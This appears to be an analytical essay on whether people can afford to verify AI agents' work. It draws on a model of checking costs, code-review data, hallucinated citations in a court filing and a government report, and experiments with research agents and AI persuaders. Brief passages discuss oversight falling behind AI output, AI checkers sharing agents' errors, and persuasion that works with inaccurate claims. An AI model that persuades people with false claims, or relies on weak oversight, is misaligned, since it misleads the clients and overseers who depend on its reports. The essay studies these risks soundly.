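| Only what an automatic checker flags | About 29 | About 6 | About 34 | About 1.2 |
| As much as she can without losing time | 234 | 40 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Everything | 300 | 51 | −11 | 0 |

The row for the automatic checker uses the error rates of DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5. Those rates come from academic reports with many planted errors, so the checker could do much worse on a market report. The last row is also optimistic, because specialists working without help in that study correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims with known answers.

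Checking a random sample is more useful for detecting a bad draft than for correcting a good one. If the report has six errors, a random fifth of it will contain none of them about 26% of the time. If it has 60, the sample will contain about 12, and the analyst will know not to trust the draft. She will then have spent 11 hours and still have 40 hours of writing to do. *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a 2026 paper that models this choice, accounts for such rework. With these figures, the agent saves time overall as long as she rejects fewer than 29 of every 40 drafts.

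The time an agent saves has to be weighed against any decline in the report's quality. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) proposes dividing the time saved by the number of additional errors that reach the client. If the analyst's own report would contain three errors, checking a random fifth of the agent's draft leaves 1.8 more, so the 29 hours saved amount to about 16 hours per additional error. The agent is worth using if an additional error does the firm less harm, on average, than losing 16 hours of work. Since some errors do far more harm than others, the analyst would do better to spend her 10 hours checking the claims that the recommendation depends on.

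Lijo also models how much a careful worker should check. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average if there is one, repairing it takes ten minutes, and dealing with it later takes 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, the worker checks a better agent's drafts less, so the share of finished drafts that are still wrong stays at about 0.85%. Better agents therefore save time without making the finished work more accurate, until they are good enough to need no checking.

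To show with 95% confidence that an agent has reached that level, someone would have to check 352 drafts in full and find no errors. For reports as long as the market-entry report, this would take 17,600 hours. These results assume a simplified model in which each draft contains at most one important error.

### The model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu apply the same problem to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Each task in their model has two costs. The cost to automate is *i* / *K*, where *i* is how hard the task is to automate and *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify is

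*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and *S* is the expert's experience. A task's zone depends on whether the agent costs less than a worker's wage and whether checking costs less than the firm is willing to pay. The table illustrates the four zones with work at the coffee-machine firm.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
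|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Calculating growth rates |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Recommending whether to enter a market |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a coffee machine |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Winning a distributor's trust over several years |

The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks in the safe industrial zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose people can afford to check 30% of all tasks, and agents are cheap enough for 20%, half of which people can afford to check. The verifiable share is then 10%, and another 10% of tasks are in the runaway risk zone. If agents become cheap enough for every task, the verifiable share rises only to 30%, while the runaway risk zone grows to 70%.

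The gap can be misleading. In the example it starts at minus 10 percentage points, even though a tenth of all tasks are already cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the risk comes from the tasks in the runaway zone.

They also conclude that if agents take over junior analysts' work and no other practice replaces it, fewer people will become expert enough to check reports in the long term. In the model, halving practice eventually halves the stock of experience and doubles the cost of checking at a given wage. Hiring more experienced people may not help if their wages rise faster than their speed. For example, if an expert with twice the experience checks twice as fast but earns 2.8 times as much, each check costs about 40% more.

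### What the model assumes

The central result depends on the assumption that human checking stays slow. Greater computing power lowers the cost to automate a task, but computing power is not in the formula for the cost to verify it, so the share of tasks that agents can do must eventually outgrow the share that people can check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) similarly assumes that people must review work that cannot be checked automatically, such as standard reports, so their effort grows in proportion to the amount of work.

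In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, if AI does the checking, the cost of checking also falls as computing grows, and more tasks become affordable to check. They argue that relying on AI checkers creates false confidence, because the agent and its checker make the same mistakes, and they add a large penalty for such errors. AI checkers do share many errors with each other, but the size of the penalty is another assumption. If the checkers' errors became independent enough of the agents' errors, the shortage of human attention would matter much less.

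Another assumption, that unchecked work adds nothing to production, is too strict for many purposes. A firm might reasonably use an agent's unchecked first list of possible distributors, since it will speak to them anyway before signing a contract.

The formula also counts waiting as a cost of checking, so a forecast that comes due in three years is very expensive to verify even if an expert can read it in an hour. The paper counts the wait because the expert remains responsible for the outcome during those three years, and it names corporate strategy as a field where checking is prohibitively expensive. But the wait is just as long when a person writes the forecast, so although the formula explains why strategy is hard to verify, it doesn't explain why a firm should trust an agent's strategy less than a consultant's.

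### The case for machine checking

The economist Tom Cunningham expects checking to take much less effort in future. In *LLM verification* (2025), he predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing that several models have confirmed certain properties, such as accurate facts, consistent logic and a new central idea. He expects this practice to spread from mathematics and programming to all knowledge work, and recommends asking models for both an answer and a way to verify it.

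Cunningham suggests that AI models may be relatively better referees than authors. If so, an unknown analyst with a good report could prove its quality without a famous firm's name on the cover. Easier checking would also make it more valuable to produce drafts easily, because a client could order many and find the best one. He presents this as a prediction and calls the formal models behind it "very hasty".

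Some evidence supports him. In the break-even example, an automatic checker lets the analyst remove most errors in six hours instead of 51. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare finished work from many occupations. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. But this agreement does not show that the model notices false facts.

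Machine checking also costs money. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, fact-checking an article cost several times as much as generating it, and web searches made up about two thirds of the cost of checking. Machine checking is still much cheaper than paying a person. Checking the market-entry report using DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 would cost about $350, while 50 hours of an analyst's time at $50 an hour would cost $2,500.

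Cunningham considers checking easy for properties that human judgement settles, such as whether a joke is funny, and hard for properties that depend on the outside world. This distinction implies a more serious limit. A checklist could confirm that the market-entry report is consistent and quotes its sources correctly, but not that the firm will win 5% of the market.

### What happens in workplaces

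The most detailed evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they adopted AI tools, and uses colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends.

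Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a smaller increase, about 46%, to AI. That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer.

The company responded by having people check less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Automated AI review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

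He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss hidden faults, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The study supports the claim that human review does not keep pace with agents, but it does not show that the company lost much as a result. A firm that reviewed its strategy reports less, by contrast, would have no tests to catch what the reviewers missed.

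A broader comparison gives weaker evidence that people review AI's work less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with them. The difference disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

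Direct measurements of checking time in consulting, law and research are much scarcer. The best-known consulting experiment, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, measured speed and accuracy but not checking time. Lijo recounts that consultants with AI were 25% faster on tasks that suited the model. On a task the researchers chose because the model handled it badly, they were also faster than consultants without AI but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much or seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment, and the published results don't show which.

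GDPval estimates how much time review takes, though this is not a field measurement. Its tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations and would take an expert seven hours on average. OpenAI announced that models could do them about 100 times faster than experts. But Lijo reports that the paper's own estimate for GPT-5 is only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster when an expert has to review each output and redo the failures. Even if every output were perfect, the time spent reviewing would limit the gain to 3.6 times. Newer models should fail less often, but they can pass that limit only if reviewing also gets faster.

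The difference between the announcement and the paper is a reason to be careful with figures from companies that sell AI. Surveys of their customers are even weaker evidence, because they usually record how much time people think they have saved. He and his colleagues cite early studies in which developers liked coding tools that had little or no measurable effect on their productivity.

### A court filing and a government report

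In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion containing citations that AI had invented. The firm admitted that it had not reviewed the citations properly or followed its own protocols (Bloomberg Law, *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations*, 2026). A second review also failed (Mukunda, *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, 2026). Opposing lawyers found some of the errors. The firm's lawyers must take a course before using AI, in which they are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything" (The Star, *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says*, 2026).

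Looking up a legal citation takes little time, so the firm could easily have made the check it skipped. The case is nonetheless often used to show that checking takes a lot of work. The firm's mistake came to light within days because opposing lawyers in a court case have a strong reason to look for errors, whereas the coffee-machine firm has no opponent who will read its market-entry report.

The Australian government paid Deloitte Australia A$440,000 (about $290,000) for a report on welfare. The report, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher of health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to the errors (Newsday, 2025), and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. In a revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system and said the corrections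 did not affect the findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025).

Deloitte's statement may be true, but it is much harder to check than the references. Outsiders can prove that a cited paper does not exist, but they may never notice a recommendation based on a badly chosen comparison. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often AI-assisted reports are wrong in substance. According to Mukunda, a database of incidents like Sullivan & Cromwell's grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of AI-assisted filings.

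### What clients relied on before

Firms never checked every claim in a human report either. A consultancy's client usually reads the report, questions a few figures and relies on the consultancy's reputation for the rest. If that is good enough for a consultant's work, the fair comparison is with an agent's report checked just as lightly, which would save the analyst in the example most of her 40 hours. Whether this is safe depends on how well the client's usual protections work for agents.

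Reputation can only partly replace checking. A consultant who has given good advice on several foreign markets will probably give good advice on the next one. Agents are less predictable, because they can do one task very well and fail at another that looks similar. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which using AI is like crossing a river on planks, some sturdy and some wobbly. A traveller who can't tell which planks will fail may prefer to row across, even if most are sound. An agent's record can also go out of date when its developer replaces the underlying model.

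An agent's reputation could rest on more evidence than a person's, because thousands of clients can use the same model and a tester can give it the same questions many times before anyone relies on it. The 17,600 hours of checking in the earlier example would be far too much for one client, but 10,000 clients could split the work into less than two hours each if they used the agent for similar tasks and shared the results.

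Readers also use a report's presentation as a clue to its quality, since analysts who take care over their tables often take care over their numbers. Cunningham shows in a simple model that this clue loses its value when AI makes it easy to polish a report. Readers must then rely more on other clues, such as the author's reputation, unless AI also makes it easier to judge quality directly.

An agent's work can still carry liability if a person or company accepts responsibility for it. Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer to the judge, and Deloitte had to return part of its fee. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, describes a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted text by traditional legal research. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to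 verify its outputs*, Catalini expects companies to go further and sell insured results, which he calls "liability as a service".

Responsibility encourages a seller to check its work only to the extent that it pays for the client's losses. A consultancy that would bear a tenth of the loss from bad advice has a financial reason to make only the checks that save the client at least ten times what they cost. Deloitte refunded only part of its fee, and the errors behind that refund were easy to prove. Carelessness behind a poor market-entry recommendation would be much harder to prove.

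Sampling carries over best to agents, because a client can check a fifth of an agent's claims as easily as a fifth of a consultant's. But the client may have to interpret the result differently. A consultant who gets 60 sampled facts right has shown some care, so the rest of the work is more likely to be careful too. An agent can copy 60 facts correctly and still draw a bad conclusion from them, as Kosmos did with its accurate data on mouse brains. A client who samples an agent's report should include some of its syntheses, even though each takes far longer than ten minutes to check.

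## Whether verifiability is what holds agents back

Checking a strategy report can take people so many hours that using an agent isn't worth it, but that doesn't explain why agents would be worse at writing strategy reports than at writing programs. The usual explanation, that strategy is hard to verify, rests on four premises.

1. Agents do better, compared with skilled people, where results are easy to check.
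2. The ease of checking causes the difference.
3. Neither skills learned on checkable tasks nor substitute checks make up for a missing check.
4. No other weakness would hold agents back first.

The best-known advocates of the idea don't go as far as claiming that verifiability is what holds agents back. Wei's law leaves open how AI will do on tasks that are hard to verify, and Karpathy considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI can do, which doesn't rule out other causes. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists hard-to-verify tasks first among the limitations, but it also lists long tasks, messy environments, unreliability, poor adaptation to a particular job and a lack of original insight.

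### Do agents do better where results can be checked?

The fairest comparison gives one agent both kinds of work in the same project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to write its own paper on it. The agent had $3,000 for model use, plus computing for experiments. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper like a conference submission. Because the originals were not yet public, the agent could not have found or memorised their results.

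The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The graders nevertheless gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They objected to poorly chosen data and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. An agent gets an error message when an experiment crashes but no such signal when its dataset is too small to settle the question.

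This supports the first premise, though two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. When the researchers repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, most of the same faults appeared.

Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review. In 2025, one of three manuscripts by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold of a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review also involves a lot of chance. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

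Few such tests exist because most evaluations use tasks that a program or model can score. Kirgis and colleagues list 15 evaluations and demonstrations of automated AI research. Twelve use an automatic score or a model judge, and three use human reviewers.

Unreliable grading also distorts the scores on work that is hard to check. If an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks and the grader misjudges 20% of both successes and failures, the measured success rate is 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). An agent that succeeds at only 10% of tasks would score 26%. Grading errors like these pull scores toward 50%, so they could account for part of any measured difference between software and other work.

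Agents also fail at some tasks that are easy to check. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by researchers at Epoch AI in which leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, played a complex board game and wrote down what they had learned. The models had not improved after 30 attempts. AISI cites Project Vend, in which Anthropic had an earlier Claude model run a vending machine. The machine did not make a profit, even though profit is easy to measure.

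Neither case refutes Wei's law, because developers may never have trained these models on that board game or on running a shop. But both show that a clear score is of little use to an agent that cannot learn from it while working.

### Is verifiability the cause?

Besides having tests, software differs from strategy work in at least five ways that could also explain why agents are better at software.

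| Rival explanation | Why it would favour software | What would separate it from verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | Programmers have published huge amounts of code | Results on tasks with many examples but no good check, such as opinion essays, and on tasks with few examples but a good check, such as programs in a rare language |
| Wholly digital work | An agent can read and change everything involved | Results on hard-to-check work that is also entirely digital |
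| Missing organisational context | A project's files contain much of what a programmer needs to know | Whether agents catch up when a firm gives them its files and meeting notes but no new check |
| Tacit knowledge | Programmers write down more of what they know than strategists do | Whether agents catch up after studying many records of experts at work, without any scores |
| Developers' priorities | AI companies write software themselves and sell coding tools | Results on checkable tasks that developers have neglected, and on hard-to-check tasks in which they have invested heavily |

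A lack of digital access cannot be the only thing holding agents back. The research projects in the study by Kirgis and colleagues took place entirely on computers, but the agents failed at the open-ended parts.

The amount of training data is not a complete explanation either. The web has far more essays than formal proofs, yet AI has recently translated long research proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But data and verifiability are hard to separate, because developers can use a checker to create training data. They can have a model write thousands of proofs, keep those that pass and train on them, but they cannot reliably do the same with strategy papers.

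Context matters even in software. In METR's study, maintainers rejected some changes that had passed the tests because the code did not follow the project's standards. Context probably matters more in business. Suppose the coffee-machine firm's finance director has ruled out opening a foreign office, but only in conversation. If an agent then recommends opening one, its advice is useless, and making its sources easier to check would not have helped.

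Tacit knowledge is the hardest of the five to separate from verifiability. An experienced consultant may see that a market forecast is too optimistic without being able to explain how. The consultant has knowledge that the agent lacks, but is also a slow and expensive verifier. If an agent improved after developers trained it on thousands of such verdicts, either missing knowledge or missing verification could explain its earlier failures.

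Verifiability may explain developers' priorities. A company that can measure progress on code every day, but must pay experts to measure progress on strategy, has good reason to work on code first. Verifiability would then still be the underlying cause, but spending more on expert grading could reduce its effect.

A direct experiment could settle much of this. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same documents about past market entries, scoring one copy's reports as accurately as possible and the other's with a deliberately unreliable judge. They would then compare the two copies on new cases. Since both would have the same data, context and budget, any consistent difference would come from the quality of the scoring. The experiment would need many cases because luck affects how market entries turn out.

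Lack of verifiability is probably a cause of the gap between how well agents do in software and in strategy work, because training on scored attempts clearly works and needs scores. But existing evidence does not show how much of the gap would remain if strategy work had as much data, context and investment as software.

### Do skills carry over?

Even if developers can train agents only on checkable tasks, the skills agents learn may transfer to other work. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is evidence against this, since it improved at mathematics but remained weak at open-ended work. However, it was an early model, and skills may transfer better in other systems.

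Kirgis and colleagues found a sign that some skills carry over from tasks with checkable answers to open-ended work. In trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote almost unreadable papers. With extended reasoning, its literature review impressed the graders, who also found its first hypotheses similar to their own. If developers improved that reasoning mainly by training on mathematics and code, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, then the training also helped with work that has no answer key. But the papers were still not good enough, and Anthropic may have trained the model on open-ended work too.

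Persuasion provides stronger evidence that AI can do well without an answer key. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about an unrelated topic.

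| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for bonuses. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

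In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the unrelated chat. A conversation with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI persuaders were widely available models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which the researchers simply instructed to persuade. These results refute the strong claim that agents must lag behind people wherever there is no right answer. They count less against the idea that verifiability matters, because persuasion has a measurable result. Persuasion also comes close to meeting Karpathy's conditions for practice, since a conversation takes about 14 minutes, each new participant allows a fresh start, and a rating provides the score. The researchers also told the AI to persuade by providing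 information because earlier measurements had shown that this strategy worked best.

AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Matching elite debaters under those limits is still impressive, but making more claims would not necessarily improve the coffee-machine firm's market-entry report.

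Persuasion also shows the risk of rewarding a measurable result that differs from the one people need. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants were mostly unable to tell them apart. If developers rewarded a research agent for convincing its clients, it could learn to convince them of bad advice as well as good.

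The immediate score was also a poor measure of lasting change. Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Can substitute checks close the difference?

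Mathematics shows how much an automatic check can add and how much work it leaves. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it grouped into 372 sets of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 open problems, so it claimed results on roughly 9%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and supplied complete Lean proofs for 42%.

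A 9% success rate is very useful when a program can recognise the successes, but a strategy agent with the same rate would be worthless to a client who could not tell its successes from its failures. The manuscripts without Lean proofs fall between these cases, because experts can check them, but only by reading hundreds of long, specialised arguments.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publishing them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

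Nobody had read all 722 manuscripts closely within a day, so the three withdrawals do not give an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He is most concerned about the proofs without Lean verification. If he is right, the model writes mostly sound proofs even when no program has checked them, so its skill has carried over from checked to unchecked mathematics. However, these are much closer to each other than mathematics is to strategy.

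A Lean proof can greatly reduce what people have to read. One manuscript proves a new result about the Riemann zeta function in 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement takes up only nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. A mathematician who trusts Lean can read those nine lines to find out what has been proved.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the collection. The check matters because a paper and its Lean code can differ. Earlier, in September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s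 approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but readers of the paper are studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

Mathematicians also cannot use Lean to decide which results deserve their attention. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant. Only one of the 30 had a Lean proof. People therefore still have to choose and understand results, even when a computer can confirm that they are true.

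The range of things computers can check is growing quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* said that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. OpenAI says its model took 88 hours to find a solution for the Navier–Stokes proof in September and another 17 to formalise and verify it (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). In October, the company reported two more proofs that it had formalised within a day of generating them, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи*.

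A task's verifiability can therefore change. In mathematics, a model that translates proofs into Lean can provide a check that was missing, which contradicts the premise that substitutes cannot make up for a missing check. Most of a market-entry report cannot be translated this way because it has no precise formal meaning. A program could confirm that a sales forecast follows from its assumptions, but no translation would show whether buyers care more about fast repairs than about price. The substitutes available for reports, such as rubrics, help much less when the main risk is a false assumption.

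Developers also leave out checks that they could easily provide. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code. Only 38% released what others need to reproduce a run, such as a log of the system's steps or the seeds that fix its random choices. Likewise, only 38% reported any method for checking whether a result was new. This last figure is less certain because the people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about which files were available.

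By contrast, the "Robot Scientist" project, which ran automated experiments on yeast two decades ago, recorded its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form. Part of the present difficulty therefore comes from how developers build and publish their systems. But good records do not guarantee good research. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues provided a script that reproduced all their results, and the graders still rejected the papers.

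### Does something else hold agents back first?

If missing checks were the main obstacle, an agent that knew what was wrong with its work should be able to improve it. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents' papers reviewed by external AI reviewing tools and by a second agent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. The second agent never recommended acceptance, however many times the first revised its paper.

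The AI reviewer also raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. In one project, the agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. The human grader called this "a huge leap". The AI reviewer had already objected that failures with six hand-designed measures did not establish the conclusion.

The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. One had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had about 110 hours left. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

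These failures look more like poor judgement than poor checking. But the review process also had weaknesses. It listed the most serious flaws alongside many minor ones, so the agents had little help in deciding what to fix first. It usually rated the papers "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdict. One external tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave this recommendation too much weight.

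Both papers were also bad, so the study cannot show whether the second agent could tell good papers from bad ones or would have rejected any paper. An agent that rejects every paper has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless for choosing between papers. Testing the second agent on good papers as well would show which explanation is right.

The result also doesn't explain why the agents had poor judgement. Developers may have failed to teach them good judgement because they had no reliable way to score research decisions in training. In that case, poor verifiability limited what the agents learned, even though they had a reviewer while they worked. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. The lack of reliable scoring was probably the main obstacle if an agent trained on accurate reviews starts to redesign its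 experiments, but not if it only learns to write more careful caveats.

Other failures were not caused by missing checks. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, although a program can count pages instantly. The agents could see how much time and money they had left but used both badly. They also lost track of some instructions during the project. An agent with these weaknesses would struggle on a long strategy project even if there were a perfect test for strategy papers.

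The researchers disagree about the main cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or became stuck on their first conclusions. Two-thirds of those surveyed before the experiments said limitations of the agent software might explain a failure. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol makes that explanation less likely. However, the researchers spent less time adapting the software for that model, and newer models may do better.

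It may also be a mistake to look for a single factor that comes first, because the difficulty of checking matters more to a slow learner. The time an agent needs to learn a skill is roughly

scored attempts needed / scored attempts available per year.

Easier checking increases the number of graded attempts available for training, and better learning reduces the number an agent needs. A consultancy that learned the results of 50 market entries a year would take about 106,000 years to match the 5.3 million graded attempts used to train R1-Zero. If an agent could learn from 100 cases, the consultancy would have enough in two years. This calculation shows only how strongly the two factors interact, because R1-Zero's total is not the minimum a model needs and market outcomes are much noisier than grades on math problems.

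People learn to give strategic advice from few outcomes, with help from teachers, colleagues and written cases. According to AISI, some experts think AI will not be able to automate most cognitive work until models can keep learning from experience after release. If developers achieve that, agents could become much better at strategy even if strategy papers remain as hard to check as they are now.
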